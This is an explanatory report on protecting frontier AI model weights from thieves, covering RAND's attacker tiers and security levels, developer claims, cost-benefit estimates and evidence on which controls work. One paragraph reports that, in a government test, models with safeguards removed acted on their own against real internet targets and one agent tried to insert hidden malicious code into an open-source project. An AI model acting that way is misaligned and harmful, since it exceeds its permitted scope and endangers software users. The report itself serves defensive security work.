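# Which security controls buy the most protection against each tier of attacker, and what they cost

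## The attackers, the security levels and what is being protected

A security control is any technical, physical or organisational measure that helps to prevent, detect or limit an attack, such as a password rule or a guarded building with no network cable leading out of it. Most controls also get in the way of legitimate work, so the full cost of a control is its purchase price plus the staff time, the upkeep and the work it slows or prevents. A control's marginal protection is how much it lowers the chance of a successful attack when added to the controls an organisation already has. This depends on the attacker. A hardware sign-in key can stop a criminal who uses a fake login page but make very little difference to an intelligence service that has recruited the system administrator.

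The weights of a frontier AI model (one at least as capable as the best models of its day) are especially hard to guard because both criminals and states have reasons to want them.

### What a thief would be taking

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND that gave the field most of its vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

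A thief skips all of that and needs only two things besides the weights to run the model. The first is computing power, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second is knowledge of the architecture, which is how the weights fit together, and an attacker may be able to infer that from the weights themselves.

The loss is also permanent. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice for a long time and cannot delete the copy from the thief's computers. A breach that gives outsiders access to a model without its weights is easier to contain. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The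 key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own account. It could do so because the models were still running on systems it controlled, which would not have been true of stolen weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

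In *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release. A criminal would then have a capable model that refuses nothing and that nobody monitors. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as stricter customer checks and better defences against copying a model through its outputs make the other routes harder. States have more to gain. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect a frontier model's value to come increasingly from automated research inside the laboratory and less from serving customers, which would give rival states strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model.

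Weights run to terabytes, so exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's systems) takes time and leaves traces. Controls that rely on the size of weights don't protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, that an insight can leak in a brief conversation. They also judge the attack surface (all the systems, interfaces and people through which an attacker could get in) to be broader for insights than for weights.

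### Five tiers of attacker

RAND grades attacks by "operational capacity", in five tiers from OC1 to OC5. The 2026 follow-up reproduces the 2024 definitions unchanged.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; skilled hackers firing at random |
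| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; the insider has the reverse | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
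| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Attackers' budgets grow a million-fold from OC1 to OC5. They rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. OC1 to OC3 are the lower tiers, and OC4 and OC5 are the state tiers.

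The tiers classify operations, even though the examples are all actors. A capable gang that uses an old exploit against the whole internet is running an OC2 operation at most. The same gang can reach OC3 by targeting one victim for months. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year (RAND cites a press report of 231 by US spy agencies in 2011) but only a handful at OC5. RAND also warns that the tiers are thresholds on a continuum, so an attacker can fall between two of them.

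Attackers at each tier have the abilities of every tier below. An intelligence service can send a phishing email just as a criminal can, and will if that is enough. An organisation worried about OC4 therefore still needs the routine measures meant for OC2.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has a badge and a working account. Thiergart's talk gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. Because the tiers are cumulative, a state that recruits or plants an employee has the insider's access plus everything in the OC4 row.

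The budgets cover only the specific operation. A state that has already built its tools and network of access pays far less per attack than an outsider starting from nothing, so pricing an attack from scratch makes the state look more constrained than it is. Some tools are also very cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable, well within an OC1 budget, that can give its owner full remote control of a device.

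The headcounts are probably the most outdated part of RAND's levels. They measure human labour, and AI now supplies some of that, so one person with $1,000 can buy more skill than when RAND defined the levels. Thiergart noted that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the vendor, for which no patch exists) in the Linux kernel. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with safeguards removed. The site rud.is reports that in ten of the runs models acted on their own against real targets on the internet, and that in the most serious case an agent tried to insert hidden malicious code into an open-source project.

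### Five security levels

RAND matches each attacker tier with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection it judges necessary to thwart that tier. The levels are also cumulative, so SL3 includes all of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacks it should thwart | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Ordinary good practice: software updates, commercial security tools, and sign-in with more than a password (multifactor authentication) |
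| SL2 | Most of OC2 | The same kind of practice, applied everywhere: weights only on servers, hardware sign-in keys, mandatory outside testing |
| SL3 | OC3 | Defence against insiders: narrow interfaces to the weights, several people to approve access, an insider programme |
| SL4 | Most of OC4 | Critical protections in hardware, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most of OC5 | Isolation: weights on a network with no outside connection, except for production use |

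SL1 and SL2 together are roughly the security a well-run technology company would want anyway. The main risk at these levels is overlooking some part of the business, such as one where nobody enforces the password policy. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model and names them as one of the biggest risks to an organisation that stops at that level. From SL3 upwards, the measures begin to noticeably reduce productivity, and RAND also calls for a growing number of independent layers of defence.

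RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacker that level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" its attacker. RAND added in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

An organisation reaches a security level when it can defeat a certain kind of attacker. The measures in the right-hand column come from RAND's benchmarks, which list the minimum that experts think this requires. An organisation can implement every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker, for example because someone left a less secure copy on a forgotten server. Extra spending on defences against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak defences against another. RAND offers the lists as a starting point for security teams and explicitly not as a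 compliance standard. It generally advises organisations to get mature versions of one level's controls working before they pay for the next level's, since cost and effort rise steeply.

### Where RAND's judgements come from

The levels are based on expert opinion. RAND's team interviewed 32 people: six national security officials specialising in information security, six prominent security experts from industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

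The team compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories from the interviews and the literature. Four of the categories are familiar from digital security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The team included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it called it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public.

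Each route then received a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five tiers. Experts gave estimates, commented on the draft scores and debated some of them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. A countermeasure generally belongs to the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes score 1 for all the lower tiers and above 1 for at least one state tier, so some controls make sense only against states.

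It is tempting to read a 4 as "80 per cent likely to lose the weights", and that would be wrong several times over.

- The score concerns a single operation. If one attempt has a 5 per cent chance and twenty independent groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. (The 5 per cent is only an illustration. RAND publishes no conversion from scores to probabilities.)
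- The victim is an average technology company with nothing beyond SL1 protection. An attack aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, is the exception, and there the experts assumed that the victim had that defence.
- Success means a real step towards the weights. It need not mean getting them.
- The score reflects the attacker's willingness as well as ability, and it takes whichever actor within the tier is best at that attack. An OC3 score for bribery and an OC3 score for software exploits may describe quite different people.

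The numbers are more reliable for the lower tiers than for the state tiers. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3, and their opinions on SL1 and SL2 converged. They disagreed fundamentally about the state tiers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about particular measures, including how many people should have access to the weights. The scores for state attackers may be too low, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

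The experts agreed more about which measures belong in each security level than about which of them provide most of the protection, so RAND's lists are much better evidence of what a complete defence contains than of what to buy first.

### Where AI developers place themselves

Anthropic gives the most explicit account, though it uses its own terms. Its stronger tier of safeguards, ASL-3, aims to make weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls, including bandwidth limits, hardware sign-in keys and a second employee's approval for access to the weights. It also lists the attackers excluded from that aim: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders include anyone who has persistent access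 to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

In RAND's terms this looks like SL3 against outsiders, but it leaves out the most dangerous insiders, whom full SL3 covers. The exclusion matters because an outsider who takes over a privileged employee's account has in practice become an insider. The scope had not changed by August 2026. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in that month's risk report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar for stopping sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days.

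Anthropic's safety roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 July 2027 for completing a strong majority of a long list of hardening measures. The company has also built prototypes of isolated environments to find out how much they reduce productivity. It warns that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Google DeepMind comes closer to RAND's scale. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets a "Security Level 2+" standard for misuse risks, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The commentary describes this standard as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the kinds of attacker SL3 covers. The company sets the standard itself, and the same commentary criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with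 limited outside accountability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models under the EU's AI Act, a legal phrase that is hard to place on RAND's five-point scale.

Outside estimates tend to be a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an independent analysis, puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3. Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 had most of them finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few perhaps starting on SL4, and some much further behind. Neither estimate puts the industry at SL4, and Anthropic's exclusions suggest that "broadly SL3" overstates at least one company's protection against insiders. Thiergart now co-leads a task force with members from the laboratories, government and data-centre firms, which published the draft SL5 standard in March 2026. The task force wants laboratories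 to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

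## Estimating what a control buys for its cost

RAND's lists of measures for each security level come without an order of purchase. A rough formula can supply one. For a given attacker tier:

> yearly benefit = serious attempts per year × (success chance before − success chance after) × loss per success

Dividing that benefit by the control's full cost per year gives the dollars saved per dollar spent.

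A serious attempt is an operation that an attacker of that tier pursues against this organisation. An automated scan that finds nothing and goes no further doesn't count. The success chance is the chance that one such attempt gets the attacker the weights, or whatever else the organisation is guarding. "Before" means with every existing control running, so the drop in success chance from before to after is the control's marginal protection. RAND's feasibility scores are a looser measure and can't be used as these chances.

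Loss per success is the damage from one theft, in dollars, and it is the least certain number in the formula. After a theft by a gang, the developer might pay for a clean-up and a ransom and lose some customers. Estimating the damage from a rival state running its own copy of a frontier model is closer to guesswork, and the developer also has to decide whether to count harm to people outside the company.

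Here is one control, A, set against two attackers, with purely illustrative numbers.

| | Criminals | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 1 |
| Success chance before | 5% | 60% |
| Success chance after | 1% | 58% |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly benefit | $2 million | $20 million |
| Full cost per year | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Saved per dollar spent | $5 | $50 |

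Control A cuts the criminals' chance of success by four-fifths and the state's by only a thirtieth. It returns ten times as much against the state, though, because a successful state attack would cause a loss 200 times bigger. So the fact that a control wouldn't stop an intelligence service is a weak reason to reject it. Since one purchase works against both attackers, the organisation can add the two benefits and count the cost once, which here gives $55 of benefit per dollar spent.

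The $50 return depends almost entirely on the assumed $1 billion loss, though. With a loss of $50 million it would be $2.50, and nobody knows which loss figure is nearer the truth for a stolen model. Ranking controls within a tier avoids this problem. If control B costs $2 million a year and cuts the state's chance from 60 to 45 per cent, it buys 7.5 percentage points per million dollars, while A buys 5. B is the better purchase against the state whether the loss is $50 million or $50 billion, because the loss and the number of attempts are the same for both controls. But if B only cuts the criminals' chance from 5 to 4 per cent, it buys half a point per million against them while A buys 10, so a single ranking of A and B would be wrong for one of the two attackers.

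The loss cancels only when the controls leave it alone. Backups make a ransomware attack much cheaper to survive, for example, so their benefit lies mostly in a smaller loss. (They do nothing about copied weights.)

The formula also counts the full loss for every theft, which can overstate the benefit. Ten attempts a year give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one theft if each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and about a 10 per cent chance if each has a 1 per cent chance. If a second theft of the same weights adds little damage, the benefit against criminals is closer to $1.5 million than $2 million, and the return falls to about $3.80 per dollar.

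Each control an organisation buys also changes how much protection the next one adds. If A and B block the same route, an organisation that already has A will get much less than 15 points from B.

### Counting the full cost

The purchase price can be the smallest part of a control's cost. Someone has to install the control, maintain it, investigate its false alarms and help the people it locks out, and everyone else loses time working around it.

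Suppose the $0.4 million above covered only licences, staff and upkeep, and that control A also takes five minutes a day from each of 400 researchers. That is about 7,300 hours over 220 working days. At $150 an hour the delay costs $1.1 million, so the full cost is $1.5 million and the return against criminals drops from $5 to about $1.30 per dollar. At a frontier laboratory, which is racing its competitors, an hour of delayed research is probably worth more than the researcher's pay. Prototyping a control, as Anthropic has done with isolated environments, is a way to measure that loss before committing to the control.

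For a ready-made cost rating, there is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents*. The directorate (ASD) is Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. It rates 37 measures for effectiveness, potential user resistance, upfront cost and maintenance cost. These are four of them:

| Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Maintenance cost |
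|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic defences against exploits in the operating system | Excellent | Low | Low | Low |
| Application allowlisting (letting only approved programs run) | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Continuous detection and response, with automated analysis of central logs | Excellent | Low | Very high | Very high |
| Personnel management, such as ongoing vetting and closing leavers' accounts at once | Very good | High | High | High |

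ASD advises organisations to start with the threat that concerns them most and implement the "essential" measures against it, then the "excellent" ones, and continue down the ratings until the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't calculate a ratio of protection to cost. Within each step, it suggests starting with high-risk users and computers, which gives more protection per dollar.

Of the eight essential measures, five have a high upfront cost and three a medium one. Five of the 37 measures rate low on all three kinds of cost, but only one of those five, the exploit defences in the table, is rated above "very good". Some expensive measures also do little. For example, capturing network traffic for later analysis has a high upfront cost, but ASD rates its effectiveness as "limited".

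ASD suggests a different order of measures for each kind of attacker. It once ranked them by number, but dropped the numbers because some readers misinterpreted them. Against insiders who steal data, it starts with controlling USB sticks and other removable storage, followed by filtering outgoing web traffic and email. ASD rates both only "very good" and expects strong resistance to the storage rules, but it puts them first because an insider already has an account and can carry the data out by hand.

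These categories don't match RAND's tiers closely. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) groups foreign intelligence services with other outsiders who steal data, so a buyer can't tell how a measure's effect on OC3 differs from its effect on OC4. ASD's companion guidance, first published in 2010 and last updated in February 2017, describes allowlisting as a reasonable barrier to low and moderately sophisticated incidents, depending on how the organisation configures it. That is a modest description of an "essential" measure, and an OC4 team is well above moderate sophistication.

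The cost table is also dated. It includes advice on Adobe Flash, a browser add-on that Adobe retired in 2020. On 15 October 2026 the agency launched a new framework, *ASD Essentials*, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial equipment and cloud services, though the older eight measures remain available during the transition. The table's four columns are still a good template, but an organisation should fill them in with its own figures.

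User resistance belongs on both sides of the formula, because people who dislike a control find ways around it. *Counting the costs*, a report from the US think tank the Atlantic Council, gives the example of old US government guidance that called for complicated passwords and frequent resets. In theory this made passwords harder to guess, but many people met the rules by capitalizing the first letter and adding a number at the end, which they raised by one at each reset.

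### Four kinds of evidence

Buyers can see a control's cost much more easily than how far it lowers an attacker's chance of success. Evidence of that reduction can come from four places.

| Evidence | What it can show | Tiers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Whether firms with a control have fewer costly incidents | OC1 to OC3, mainly criminals after money |
| Account telemetry (a provider's records of sign-ins and break-ins) | How well a control protects one account, over very large numbers of accounts | Mostly OC1 and OC2, plus some targeted attacks |
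| Attack simulations and red teams (hackers an organisation hires to attack it) | Whether a control stops a particular attack, with everything else the same | Up to about OC3, and fragments of OC4 |
| Expert scoring | What informed people believe, including about attacks that never became public | All five |

Insurance claims data come closest to measuring the outcome a buyer cares about. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Its "signal strength" for each control is the probability of a claim among firms without the control divided by the probability among firms with it. Software that enforces secure settings on every machine had the highest, at 5.58. If the control caused the whole difference, it would cut the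 chance of a claim by about 82 per cent.

It almost certainly didn't. In the same data, 96 per cent of firms had that control, and the few without it were probably careless in other ways too. Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately and warns against multiplying the ratios, because firms tend to adopt controls together.

Requiring multifactor authentication (MFA) for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85, which taken literally means that firms that did so were more likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. It finds a modest benefit, with a signal strength of 1.44, for firms that used MFA for remote access, administrators and critical data alike.

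Firms that attract more attacks tend to buy more protection, which can make a useful control look useless or even harmful. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships in cyber risk lead to spurious results of this kind.

Claims data also become less useful for judging a control as more firms adopt it, because fewer firms without it are left for comparison. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms with a target deadline for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 per cent between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 studies. The newer study therefore concentrates on how well firms use their controls, which brings back the problem of carelessness. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that regularly rehearse their response to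 a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mostly help after a break-in, so the company credits the better habits that planning encourages, but it could equally be that well-run firms hold more rehearsals.

MFA looks far more effective in account telemetry. Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, cite research on Microsoft accounts in which MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. A signal strength of 1.44 implies a cut of only about 31 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. If, say, three in ten break-ins at a firm start with a stolen sign-in, then blocking 99 per cent of those removes only about 30 per cent of all break-ins. Woods and Seymour suggest two other reasons for the gap: firms roll MFA out unevenly, and Marsh's larger clients may face more capable attackers. They also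 cite rare data on the same control against weaker and stronger attackers, from a study of Google accounts in which sign-in checks tied to a device stopped 94 per cent of phishing-based attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones.

Simulations and red teams are the most direct way to estimate a control's effect for the formula, since the tester can run the same attack with the control on and then off. How useful the result is depends on how realistic the attack is. One exercise, which Woods and Seymour criticise, tested Cyber Essentials, the UK government's scheme of basic controls, on paper. The researchers invented four firms and drew 200 flaws at random from a list of about ten thousand real ones. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of the 137 flaws that could have affected the firms. But the exercise assumed prompt patching and drew flaws at random, whereas attackers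 choose the most useful ones, and only about 5 per cent of known flaws are ever exploited.

Exercises with live opponents avoid that last problem. In *Control effectiveness*, Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021) studied controls through a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to reach planted targets. Red teams attack the real organisation, but their clients have good reason to keep the results private, since a list of what worked would help the next attacker. Red teams also work within rules that stop them from bribing an engineer, threatening anyone's family or tapping a phone line, so they can imitate only part of what a state would do.

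Expert scoring can cover every tier because experts can give an opinion on any attacker. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 security practitioners to rate 20 standard controls on a five-point scale. Every control got a rating of "effective" or "very effective" from a majority. The practitioners could each pick up to three favourites, but no control got more than seven votes. They also disagreed about which controls were least effective. RAND's experts also struggled to pick out the most useful measures.

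Axon and colleagues also found a weak tendency for people to rate controls higher when they thought fewer organisations used them. This may be because good controls are hard to deploy, or because people think well of tools they haven't yet seen fail.

Expert judgement is more useful when it is based on cases. ASD draws on its own incident responses and on penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) of Australian government organisations. When Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) looked for trustworthy rankings of controls, it rejected many sources, including government ones, whose methods were not publicly explained. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* lists the three it kept, including ASD's eight essential measures.

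### Why the evidence thins out towards the top

For criminals, a buyer can set claims, telemetry and test results side by side. For OC5 there is little except expert opinion.

Part of the reason is that a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy can copy a file and leave without the victim finding out or anyone having a reason to file a claim. The Atlantic Council lists such silent failures, along with underreporting and hard-to-total indirect costs, as obstacles to measuring harm even from ordinary incidents. When US government auditors complained in 2024 that the national cybersecurity strategy had no outcome measures, the White House office in charge replied that none existed in the field. Measuring harm is even harder for the state tiers because the officials who know of such attacks mostly can't publish them.

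There are also too few state operations to measure a control's effect by counting successes. A fair trial would need roughly 280 attempts with the control and 280 without to detect a fall in criminals' success from 5 to 1 per cent, but about 9,500 of each to detect a fall in state attackers' success from 60 to 58 per cent. (Both figures come from the standard calculation, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.) Even at the 231 operations a year reported for US spy agencies, the second trial would take about eighty years, and the attackers would have changed their methods long before it ended.

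The market price of an exploit is a poor estimate of its cost to a state that already has its own stock.

A buyer can instead use the formula to find the smallest improvement that would justify a control's cost. For control A against the state, that is $0.4 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.04 percentage points. No expert can tell 0.04 points from zero, so when the loss is that large, almost any control that has some effect will be worth its cost. Comparing controls with each other then matters far more than testing whether each one is worth buying.

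Engineering calculations can help assess a few controls where statistics can't. If a cap limits how fast data can leave a building, dividing the size of the weights by the permitted rate gives the shortest time in which anyone could send them out through that connection. The calculation is the same for a teenager and an intelligence service, and an engineer can test whether the cap holds. It doesn't give the chance of a successful theft, because an intelligence service may be willing to wait or may find someone to carry the weights out on a disk.

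## Choosing a baseline set of controls

Most organisations start with a short list of controls drawn up by a public body, and hardly any work out the cost and benefit of every control. The three best-known lists, from Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom, are designed mainly to protect against the lower tiers of attacker.

Australia's list is the Essential Eight, the measures that ASD rates "essential". They are patching applications, patching operating systems, using MFA, restricting administrator accounts, letting only approved programs run, blocking or checking Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), turning off risky features in browsers and other everyday software, and keeping regular backups.

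The American list comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation. Its CIS Controls are 153 safeguards under 18 headings, sorted into three implementation groups. CIS calls the 56 safeguards in the first group essential cyber hygiene. They include keeping an inventory of every device and program, changing default passwords, closing unused accounts, training staff and naming someone to handle incidents.

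Firms need a Cyber Essentials certificate to win certain UK government contracts. The scheme has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, tight control of user accounts, and protection against malware.

| | Essential Eight | CIS, first group | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 measures, each at 3 levels of strictness | 56 safeguards | 5 controls |
| Attackers in mind | From opportunists at the lowest level to people who study one target at the highest | People attacking at random, against firms with little IT expertise | Anyone using common attacks over the internet |
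| Allowlisting | Yes | No, left to the second group | One of the options for stopping malware |
| Backups | Yes | Yes | Recommended only |
| Inventory of equipment | Yes, as part of patching | Yes | Not a control of its own |
| Proof | An assessment, internal or external | Usually self-assessment | A certificate, after a questionnaire or hands-on tests |

A firm that keeps its software up to date, switches off what it doesn't use and hands out few administrator accounts has already done much of what is on each of the three lists. None of the lists includes a limit on how much data can leave the network, though, so a laboratory could complete any of them and still have no defence designed to slow the copying of its model weights.

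### How the Essential Eight's levels follow the attacker

The Australian Signals Directorate sets the three maturity levels of its Essential Eight by the attacker's tradecraft (tools and methods) and targeting (how much effort the attacker puts into one victim). Its assessment guide describes the Level One attacker as someone who uses widely available methods, such as a public exploit for an unpatched online service, or a stolen or guessed password. This attacker will take any victim and moves on from a difficult one.

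At Level Two the attacker spends more time on a particular victim and on making the tools work, for instance by phishing for passwords and bypassing weak MFA. The Level Three attacker relies much less on public tools and adapts to the victim's weaknesses. ASD warns that even Level Three won't stop an attacker with enough time, money and determination.

In RAND's terms, Level One roughly covers OC1 and the untargeted part of OC2, Level Two covers a determined OC2 operation, and Level Three covers part of OC3. The match is loose because ASD grades attackers by method, while RAND grades operations mostly by people, time and money.

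Even at Level One, an organisation must scan its online services for missing patches every day and fix critical flaws in them within 48 hours. If one control within a measure is ineffective and nothing equivalent replaces it, the organisation can't claim to have met that measure at that level. Its overall level is that of its weakest measure, so an organisation with seven measures at Level Three and one at Level One is at Level One overall.

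ASD also raises the requirements for each level as attackers improve. In November 2023 it raised the MFA standard for Level Two. It also moved Microsoft's recommended list of programs to block from Level Three down to Level Two, because intruders increasingly use legitimate tools already on the victim's computers. An organisation that reached Level Two in early 2023 could therefore have fallen below it a year later without changing anything.

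### Where the 85 per cent comes from

The Essential Eight grew out of four measures the agency used to call the Top Four: allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrator accounts. People often claim that these four stop 85 per cent of targeted intrusions.

The Defence Signals Directorate, which later became ASD, first made the claim in *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010), where it wrote that the first four measures on its list could have prevented at least 70 per cent of the targeted intrusions it responded to in 2009. The 85 per cent figure appears in the next edition (2011) and refers to the intrusions the agency responded to in 2010.

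The claim then became broader, which matters more than the number. In a leaflet on the Top Four, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that at least 85 per cent of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 "involved adversaries using unsophisticated techniques" that the four measures would have mitigated. Its *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) dropped the year and applied the claim to the intrusions the agency "responds to" in general.

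The 85 per cent figure is the share of known break-ins, mostly at Australian government agencies, that analysts later judged avoidable. The agency didn't compare organisations with and without the four measures, and the 2010, 2011 and 2014 editions don't give the number of intrusions behind the percentages. The sample also excludes undetected intrusions.

The figure also assumes that an organisation has all four measures working together and, in the 2011 edition, that it deals with high-risk flaws within two days. It further assumes that blocked attackers would have tried nothing else, but a spy whose malicious attachment fails to open can try a stolen password the next day. Security people call this attacker substitution, and analysts can't observe it in past intrusions. An 85 per cent cut would lower a 60 per cent chance of success to 9 per cent only if attackers didn't switch methods.

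The claim is still useful, partly because of who the intruders were. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, much of the activity it saw targeted business dealings, intellectual property, scientific data and the government's intentions. That looks like espionage, carried out with simple methods because they worked. The agency's Cyber Security Operations Centre likewise told organisations with sensitive information to expect unsophisticated intrusions that succeed if security is inadequate. The Top Four therefore probably help against a state by forcing it to spend more, or risk more, to get in, though the claim doesn't show that they would keep it out.

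The agency's breakdown of an intrusion by stage is useful for anyone guarding weights. The stages are running malicious code, spreading through the network and taking data out. In the 2014 edition, only allowlisting gets a plain "yes" for the last stage. Patching and restricting administrator privileges get a "no", so they have to work before the intruder reaches the data.

The top four measures stayed the same from 2011 to 2014, but the ranking below them changed. User education fell from 8th in 2011 to 28th in 2014 because more intruders were using techniques that an educated user would not detect. MFA ranked only 16th in 2011 but is now one of ASD's Essential Eight. A baseline list needs regular revision because it is a judgement about the attacks of its time.

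### Eighteen studies of real firms

ASD's percentages come from one agency's casework. Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, looked for controls that perform well across many datasets. They excluded studies from before 2017 and accepted others only if they covered real systems facing real attackers, compared security controls or procedures, and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. These criteria ruled out, for example, laboratory tests of whether an antivirus program detects a particular virus.

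Eighteen studies remained, eleven from industry and seven from universities, covering 128 variables. The studies measured such different things that Woods and Seymour couldn't average the results, so they grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

Reducing the attack surface came first. This includes closing network ports, simplifying systems and hardening them (switching off features and tightening settings). One of the academic studies followed Fortune 500 companies over time and found that the number of open ports on a company's network predicted several signs of compromise.

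Much of an organisation's attack surface comes with its size, however, and no security team can remove it. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3 per cent more. GallagherRe, a reinsurance broker, likewise found that revenue was the best predictor of insurance claims. A small laboratory may have fewer claims than a big one simply because it is small, and a buyer who compares the two could easily credit its security controls instead.

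Patching speed ranked second among the predictors in two separate studies that matched outside scans of firms' networks with Marsh's insurance claims. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to claim. Customers running software that its vendor no longer supports or patches were 3.69 times as likely to claim, the largest effect in Coalition's data.

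External scans can't detect most internal controls, so Woods and Seymour rely heavily on Marsh's questionnaire data for those. The right-hand column below shows how much claims would fall if the control caused the whole difference.

| Control | Ratio | Implied fall in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Privileged access management (tight control of administrator accounts) | 2.92 | 66% |
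| Endpoint monitoring, which includes EDR | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

Hardening's lead is probably exaggerated because so few firms in the sample lacked it. ASD reached a similar view of administrator accounts from its own incident work, which gives some support to the ratio for privileged access management. IBM's research on breach costs found only the twelfth-largest reduction from identity and access management, but IBM measured how much a breach costs, while Marsh measured how often firms claim.

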